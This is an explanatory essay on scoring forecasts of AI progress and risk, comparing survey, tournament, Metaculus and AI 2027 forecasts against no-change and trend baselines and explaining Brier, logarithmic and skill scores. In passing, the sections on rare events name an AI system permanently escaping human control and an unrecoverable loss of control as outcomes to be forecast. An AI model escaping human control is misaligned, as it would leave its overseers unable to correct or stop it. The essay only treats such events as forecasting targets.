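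The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that individual forecasters beat neither a no-change forecast nor a continuation of the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast and no evidence that they beat the trend. The median in the 2025 survey also benefited from pooling, so its good results don't imply that a typical respondent would have beaten a no-change forecast.

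The questions about AI went differently from the rest. The institute lists the average probability that each group gave to the result that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
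| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, but overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

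The success of the simple rules is weak evidence about AI forecasts. The institute attributes it partly to questions about slow-moving quantities and unlikely events that did not happen, and a no-change forecast does well on both. On a benchmark that rose faster than people expected, anyone who predicted a smaller rise would still have beaten a forecast of no change. The published comparison covers all 38 questions together, so it doesn't show how the AI forecasts alone did against the baselines.

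Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, even though their accuracy differed on the AI questions. An average over questions on different subjects can hide opposite errors, much as the combined FrontierMath median did.

### A panel that is still forecasting

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

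The institute does not report the error of a no-change forecast, but a reader's comment below the post gives enough information for a rough estimate. According to the commenter, there were 15 hard problems, and the leading models had each solved one (6.7%). GPT-5.2 solved five (33.3%). On these figures, a no-change forecast would have missed by 26.7 percentage points and the experts by 19.3, a relative error of 0.72. One more or one fewer solved problem would have moved the score by 6.7 points. The commenter also notes that the earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added less to what AI could do than the jump in the best score suggests.

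In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, starting from 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a value of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

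The expert median implies a doubling time of about seven months, METR's original estimate for its 50% time horizon. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would have grown from 1.5 hours to about 6.4 hours by the end of December. If the year ended there, the experts would have missed by 0.9 doublings and a no-change forecast by 2.1, giving the experts a relative error of 0.44. They would have clearly beaten the no-change forecast but done much worse than a forecast that extrapolated recent growth.

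In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares the panel's forecasts, including his own, with events up to October 2026. In August 2025 he predicted a best score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. Most panelists thought that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

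Todd judges forecasts by whether AI progress was faster or slower than predicted, and doesn't compare them with a baseline. His figures show that people were too cautious, but overly cautious forecasts can still be much more accurate than a forecast of no change. If the FrontierMath forecast started from o3's 24%, though, it was only slightly more accurate, with an error of 62 points against 70 for no change.

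Timing also biases this comparison toward underestimates. A record that can only rise may pass a forecast for December at any time, showing that the forecast was too low, but nobody can confirm that a forecast was too high until the year ends. A count made in October therefore includes most of the underestimates and few of the overestimates. Todd acknowledges that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out too high. The forecasts for 2025 don't have this problem, because their deadline has passed.

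He gives two reasons for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he predicted a rate between the old and new ones. He also thought about scores in percentage points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% may be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

Dates of milestones are harder to score. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. If the solution is correct, the median forecast was about 28 years too late, but mathematicians may need several years to confirm it. The natural no-change forecast for a milestone is that it won't happen before the deadline. This forecast has no error until the milestone happens, and because it gives no date,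 its error can't be compared in years with that of a forecast that does.

### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

*AI 2027* is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within a few years. Its writers have graded it by a different method. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculate a "pace of progress", which is 1 if events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 if they moved half as fast. They put the overall pace in 2025 at about 0.65. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised it to about 0.75, and Todd cites a later estimate of 0.7 to 0.9.

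When the scenario has a quantity rising in a straight line, the pace is

pace = (actual value − starting value) / (predicted value − starting value)

In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 percentage points instead of 13, so progress was 0.19 times as fast as in the scenario.

This ratio measures everything from the starting value, so an outcome of no change always has a pace of 0. The relative error follows from the pace just as it did for a drift baseline with an outdated growth rate:

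relative error = |1 − pace| / pace

| Pace | Relative error |
|---|---|
| 0 | Undefined |
| 0.19 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 |

As with that baseline, a scenario beats a no-change forecast on any quantity with a pace above 0.5. On SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, *AI 2027* did much worse than no-change, even though its percentage error was only 14%. If a single quantity had moved at the overall pace of 0.65, the scenario's error would have been about half the no-change error. The formula applies only to single quantities, so an average pace can't be converted this way. For example, if one quantity moved at 0.5 of the predicted pace and another at 1.5, the average pace would be 1, which would suggest no error, but the relative errors would be 1.00 and 0.33.

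The pace therefore measures bias, which suits Lifland and Kokotajlo's purpose of stretching or compressing the rest of their timetable. At a pace of 0.65, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would instead fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

For the median forecasts of the 2025 survey, the same formula gives a pace of 1.06 for RE-Bench, 0.56 for SWE-bench Verified, 1.74 for Cybench, 1.35 for OSWorld and 1.04 for FrontierMath. These average 1.15, so benchmark scores rose slightly faster on average than the survey predicted. The pace was 2.27 for revenue and 0.11 for public concern. The forecast that distorted the MAPE barely affects an average of paces, because overestimating growth can't make the pace negative unless the quantity falls.

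Weights and corrections also affect the overall figure for *AI 2027*. Seven of its 15 graded predictions were about computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first so that these predictions would not dominate, according to a footnote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Averaging all 15 directly gives a mean pace of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, instead of 0.58 to 0.66.

For METR's 80% time horizon, the result depends on whether one grades the graph published with the scenario or the model behind it. The graph contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed, but 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model, so people who relied on the graph got the worse forecast.

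OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's prediction of $18 billion. The survey's respondents were more cautious about revenue and more accurate about benchmarks. Both forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified.

### Benchmarks and real work

All these scores measure how well people predicted a published number. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam objects that the benchmark numbers don't accurately measure what AI can do in practice. He reads data from inside Google as showing that its AI completes research tasks of about nine minutes 80% of the time. His adjusted figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes. Time horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 41 times as long as the Google figure. Naam attributes the gap to a selection effect, because benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier.

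Part of the gap may arise because METR's task lengths are the times a generally skilled programmer would need. Naam notes that a specialist in the relevant field could be up to ten times faster, and correcting for a tenfold difference would leave gaps of about three and four. He also relies on two companies' records of their own research work, which may not resemble other uses of AI.

An error score depends less on the size of the gap than on whether the gap changes. If real task lengths were always one-thirtieth of the benchmark's, that factor would cancel in a relative error in logs. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing. If a benchmark time horizon rises eightfold in a year and someone predicted a sixfold rise, the forecast has a relative error of 0.14 in logs. If the length of real tasks only doubled in that year, the same forecast, read as a prediction about real work,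 has a relative error of 1.58, which is worse than a forecast of no change.

A low error in forecasting a benchmark therefore doesn't show that a forecast about work is accurate, so an evaluator who cares about work needs a separate series that measures it. The 2025 survey included one such series, revenue, and the result was the opposite of what Naam's argument would suggest. Respondents predicted the benchmarks fairly well but expected only about half of the revenue that the companies went on to earn.

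## Probability forecasts of AI risks

Respondents to the 2025 survey also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its ratings of four risks. Neither the MAPE nor the MASE works for these estimates, because each outcome can only be 1 or 0.

If the event happens, a forecast of probability p has a percentage error of 1 − p. If it doesn't, every forecast above zero has an infinite error. Software that skips outcomes of zero would score only the events that happened, so a forecaster who always said 100% would have a perfect MAPE. The MASE divides by the average past change, which is zero for an event that has never happened, so it can't be calculated for such an event.

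The plain absolute error is always finite, but it gives forecasters a reason to misreport. Suppose Ann thinks an event has a 30% chance. If she forecasts f, her expected absolute error is

0.3 × (1 − f) + 0.7 × f = 0.3 + 0.4 × f

This is smallest when f is 0, so she does better by saying 0% than by saying what she believes.

### Scores that favour honest probabilities

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) calls a score strictly proper if forecasters get the best expected result only by reporting the probabilities they believe. Two such scores are common for yes-or-no events. Some writers reverse the signs, but in the versions below a lower score is better.

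Brier score = average of (p − outcome)²

logarithmic score = average of −ln(probability given to the outcome that occurred)

If the event's true chance is q, the expected Brier score of a forecast f is

q × (1 − f)² + (1 − q) × f² = q × (1 − q) + (f − q)²

Like the expected squared error on a random walk, this expected score has one term that no forecaster can remove and another that increases as the forecast moves away from the best one. The logarithmic score is also lowest on average at f = q, but it scores extreme forecasts very differently.

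| Probability given to an event that then happens | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

For a quantity, such as a benchmark score, a forecaster can give a whole probability distribution instead of one number. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares that distribution with the actual value x:

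CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − I(y))² dy

F(y) is the forecast probability of a value at or below y, and I(y) is 1 if the observed value x is at or below y and 0 otherwise. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "Will the value be at or below y?" For a single-number forecast, the CRPS reduces to the absolute error, as Gneiting notes, so it can be compared directly with the error of a no-change forecast.

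Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 50%, and a forecaster thinks next year's will be either 60% or 80%, with equal chances. The result is 80%. Between 60 and 80, the forecast's cumulative probability F is 0.5 and the outcome indicator I is 0, so the CRPS is 20 × 0.5² = 5 points. The no-change forecast misses by 30 points, so the ratio is 5/30, or about 0.17.

### Skill scores

A Brier score of 0.01 sounds excellent. But if the event happens in 1% of cases, someone who says 1% every time scores 0.0099. A skill score builds in this comparison:

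skill score = 1 − forecast's score / baseline's score

The fraction is the equivalent of the relative error for quantities, so a relative error of 0.75 corresponds to a skill score of 0.25. A skill score of 0 means no gain over the baseline, and 1 means a perfect forecast. For yes-or-no events, the usual baseline is the base rate r, the share of cases in which the event happens. Always forecasting r gives a Brier score of r(1 − r). *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026), a paper on weather forecasts, uses this baseline. The Brier score of 0.01 above therefore gives a skill score of −0.01.

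The skill score against the base rate equals (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty. Uncertainty is r(1 − r), where r is the base rate. Reliability is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate. Suppose Ann says 20% on ten questions, of which two resolve yes, and 80% on ten others, of which eight do. Her reliability is 0, her resolution is 0.3² = 0.09, and the uncertainty is 0.25, so her skill score is 0.36. If she had said 50% on all twenty, her reliability would still have been 0, but her resolution would also have been 0, and so would her skill score.

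The base rate should come from data available before the forecast. If events happened in 10% of past cases and happen in 30% of new ones, forecasting 10% for every new case gives a Brier score of 0.21 + 0.2² = 0.25. A forecaster who scores 0.23 beats this baseline but does worse than a constant forecast of 30%, which scores 0.21 but requires knowing the new rate in advance.

Skill scores can also bring back the incentive to misreport. *Forecasting* points out that percentage improvement over a baseline's Brier score is not a proper score. Suppose Ann and the baseline both put an event at 10%. The baseline's Brier score will be 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. If the evaluator divides Ann's score by the baseline's on each question, her expected ratio is 1 when she reports 10% but only 0.12, which is better, when she reports 0.14%. The small denominator distorts the result,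 as it does with the mean relative absolute error. Adding up the scores over many questions before dividing greatly reduces the problem, and subtracting the baseline's score instead of dividing by it removes the problem.

A skill score still depends on which questions a forecaster answers. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) warns that people can lower their Brier scores by choosing easy questions, so it compares each forecaster with others who answered the same question.

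### The survey's risk ratings

OpenAI's 2023 safety framework rated its models' risks before safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. The survey asked for the probability that particular ratings would rise by the end of 2025. Epoch AI lists three of the questions as having resolved yes, including one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

| Question | Median probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
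|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity reaches medium | 60% | 0.160 | 0.51 |
| CBRN reaches high | 30% | 0.490 | 1.20 |
| Model autonomy reaches medium | 65% | 0.123 | 0.43 |
| Average of the three | | 0.258 | 0.72 |
| Always saying 50% | | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| Saying that no level will change (0%) | | 1.000 | Infinite |

The respondents' forecasts did slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50% (skill score −0.03) and far better than a forecast of no change (skill score 0.74).

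How the respondents compare with the 50% baseline depends on the disputed resolution of the CBRN question. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework and dropped persuasion as a category, which voided the fourth question, to which the median respondent had given 40%. Under the new framework, OpenAI found that neither of its next models, o3 and o4-mini, reached the high level for biological and chemical risks. In May Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve the CBRN question as ambiguous, because the new framework tracked those risks differently. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes, judging that GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the original standard. A copy of the question on the public forecasting website Metaculus, *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025*, shows a 10% chance and no resolution. Without the CBRN question, the respondents' Brier score falls to 0.141, well below the baseline's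 0.25.

Many respondents had argued that AI models would struggle to devise novel threats. Epoch AI thinks they were right but underestimated how much models could help people with only basic training, which was another way to reach the high level.

Three questions are too few to show whether the respondents were good forecasters. Suppose 60%, 30% and 65% were exactly the right probabilities and the questions were independent. A forecaster who gave those probabilities would still have a 40% chance of doing worse than the 50% rule, which is the combined probability of the five outcomes, out of eight, that give a Brier score above 0.25. The actual questions were not independent, because one company issued all the ratings.

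### Metaculus's record on AI questions

In 2023, Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred of Metaculus analysed the website's resolved questions about AI, the largest scored set of forecasts on the subject. The set included 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 that asked for a number or a date. They scored two ways of combining forecasts. The "community prediction" is a median that takes account of when people forecast, while the "Metaculus prediction" gives more weight to forecasters with good records and moves the result toward 0% or 100%.

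| | Brier score | Skill score | CRPS | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.17 | 0.096 | 0.44 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.27 | 0.103 | 0.40 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0 | 0.172 | 0 |

An earlier analysis of fewer questions found a community Brier score of 0.237 and described it as near chance. Metaculus replied that even good forecasters get high scores on hard questions. If an event's true chance is between about 30% and 70%, the best possible forecast has an expected Brier score above 0.207. In a simulation that treated the community's probabilities as exactly right, the community still scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time.

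The baselines are weak, however. For yes-or-no questions, the baseline was always 50%. If 30% of the questions had resolved yes, someone who knew only that rate would have scored 0.21, almost the same as the community's score. For numerical questions, the baseline spread its probability evenly over the range chosen by the question's writer. A wider range makes this baseline worse without making anyone's forecast better. For example, if the outcome is 60 and a forecaster has a CRPS of 2, the baseline does slightly better with a range of 50 to 70, where its CRPS is 1.7, but much worse with a range of 0 to 100, where its CRPS is 9.3. A no-change or trend forecast would not depend on the range like this.

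Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found a smaller margin on 69 resolved questions commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy. About 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread of probability over the range. The forecasts averaged 0.70 on a version of the logarithmic score where higher is better and an even spread scores zero, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. They were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power and numbers of research papers, but Prieto found no overall bias when he pooled the questions because these errors cancelled out.

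Metaculus's newer analyses mostly compare how well AI systems and people forecast world events, so they don't update these figures. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) summarises those analyses and also describes a test of an AI forecaster on 64 prediction-market questions. Its developers said that 64 questions were too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from that of the market consensus. Metaculus's record on AI also has 64 yes-or-no questions, which is enough to suggest an advantage over a coin flip but too few to show which of two good forecasters is more accurate.

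### Events that have never happened

For an event with no past cases, such as an AI system permanently escaping human control, the no-change forecast is 0%. It scores perfectly every year until the event happens and then receives an infinite logarithmic penalty. A baseline needs a probability above zero, and two standard formulas supply one. If an event has happened in k of n past periods, they give the following probabilities for the next period:

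Laplace's estimate = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Jeffreys's estimate = (k + 1/2) / (n + 1)

Laplace's and Jeffreys's methods both assign probabilities to the possible rates, then update those probabilities with the data. Laplace's method treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely beforehand, while Jeffreys's gives more weight to rates near 0% or 100%.

| Years without an event | Laplace | Jeffreys | Logarithmic penalty if the event happens next year (Laplace; Jeffreys) |
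|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 12.5% | 1.61; 2.08 |
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 2.48; 3.09 |
| 30 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 3.47; 4.13 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 4.62; 5.31 |

With either formula, the evaluator must choose when to start counting. Starting in 2016 gives ten years without an event, and Laplace's formula then puts the chance for the next year at 8.3%. Starting with the first AI research in 1956 gives 70 years and a chance of 1.4%. The length of the periods also affects the result, especially for a short record. After one year without an event, Laplace's formula gives a 33% chance for the next year, but applying it month by month to the same record gives 48%. An evaluator should therefore fix the start date and period length in advance, as with the period for a growth baseline. Both formulas also assume a constant rate, which may be wrong if AI systems are becoming more capable.

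Even a perfect forecaster gains little over the no-change forecast on rare events. If an event has a true chance of q, the expected Brier score is q for a forecast of 0% and q(1 − q) for the correct forecast. Therefore

skill score over no-change = 1 − q(1 − q) / q = q

A correct forecast of 1% has a skill score of only 0.01, which helps explain why the no-change forecast did so well in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

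The logarithmic score separates low probabilities better than the Brier score does. When AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% received a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% received 0.84, both close to the no-change forecast's score of 1. Their logarithmic scores were 3.77 and 2.45. Even with the logarithmic score, though, distinguishing forecasters takes many questions. If events of some kind happen 1% of the time, a forecaster who says 1% needs about 1,070 independent questions to have an expected lead of two standard errors over one who says 0.1%, compared with about 1,960 under the Brier score.

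Some forecasts of this kind will soon resolve. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra estimated the chances of four extreme events by the end of 2026 at 10% for nearly full automation of AI research, 5% for AI that outperforms the top human expert in every field, 2.5% for AI that could sustain itself without people, and 0.5% for an unrecoverable loss of control. If none happens, her average Brier score will be 0.003, and the no-change forecast will beat it with a perfect 0. If only the first happens, she will score 0.20 and the no-change forecast will score 0.25. Cotra thinks the later events would come mainly through the automation of AI research, so the four forecasts are closely linked and provide much less evidence than forecasts on four independent questions would.

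### Yearly counts of incidents

Evaluators might forecast the number of AI incidents in a year instead of the probability of a rare event. Counts are quantities, so the MAPE and MASE apply in principle, but both are unreliable when the counts are small. If serious incidents occur independently at an average rate of two a year, there is a 13.5% chance that a given year has none, which would make the MAPE infinite. A run of identical counts would make the denominator of the MASE zero.

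Chance makes the no-change forecast, which repeats this year's count, easier to beat. If events occur at a constant rate of 2 a year, this forecast misses next year's count by 1.54 on average, because both years' counts vary randomly. A forecaster who always predicts 2 misses by 1.08 on average, for a relative error of 0.70, despite predicting no change in the risk. For small counts, the average of several years is a better baseline.

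A change in reporting can make error scores more misleading. Suppose a database recorded 10, 12 and 11 incidents in three years, and a new law then requires companies to report more of them. The next count is 22, although the true number of incidents hasn't changed. Ann forecasts 11 because she correctly expects no change in the risk, and Ben forecasts 20 because he wrongly expects a wave of accidents. Ben's error is only 2, compared with 11 for Ann.

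| | Forecast | Percentage error | MASE | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 11 | 50% | 7.3 | 1.00 |
| Ben | 20 | 9% | 1.3 | 0.18 |

Ben scores better on every error measure, and changing the measure could not correct this because the fault is in the data. The evaluator could restrict the count to incidents that would have become known under the old rules, such as those above a high threshold of damage, but that leaves fewer incidents and brings back the problem of small numbers.

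Small counts are easier to score when forecasters give a probability for each possible count. A forecaster who expects two incidents a year, with Poisson variation, assigns a 13.5% chance to zero incidents. If none occur, the logarithmic score is 2.0, whereas the percentage error for a forecast of two would be infinite.

### Forecasts that have not resolved

People can score forecasts of human extinction only if humanity survives, so the forecast with the lowest probability of extinction always gets the best score, even under a strictly proper scoring rule. Past survival is also a poor source for a base rate, because people can only observe a record with no human extinction in it.

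Forecasts of arrival dates are easier to score. A probability distribution over dates implies a probability for every deadline, and an evaluator can score each probability as its deadline passes. The error in years can't be calculated until the event happens, and a percentage error would be meaningless because calendar years have an arbitrary zero. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, while experts gave 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the superforecasters' probability, but if he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given it only 1.09 times the experts' probability (99% against 91%). In the second case, someone who considered the two groups equally credible beforehand should see only a 52% chance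 that the superforecasters' figure was the better one.

Questions about the same event with different deadlines give less evidence than the same number of independent questions. If AGI arrives in 2029, that resolves the questions for 2029, 2030 and every later year at once.

Another option is to ask people to predict each other's answers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), did this for scenarios of AI progress. Such a prediction can be scored within months, but it tests knowledge of the panel's opinions rather than of AI progress. For example, a panelist might expect 55% of the panel to choose a scenario that she gives a 20% chance. The institute changed its report's wording after a commenter objected that it had presented predicted vote shares as probabilities.

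Another way to judge long-range forecasts is by the forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100 and found that all the correlations were close to zero. Short-range skill may have little to do with long-range views, but a modest link would have been hard to detect because there were few questions and the average accuracy of the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

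Accuracy on short-range questions may be only weakly linked to accuracy on long-range risks. A forecaster can do well a year ahead by extending trends and rarely predicting a break, but a catastrophe would be such a break. Metaculus cautions that a good record over all its AI questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, eight years after people answered them, and will test forecasts over a period closer to that of the long-range risks.
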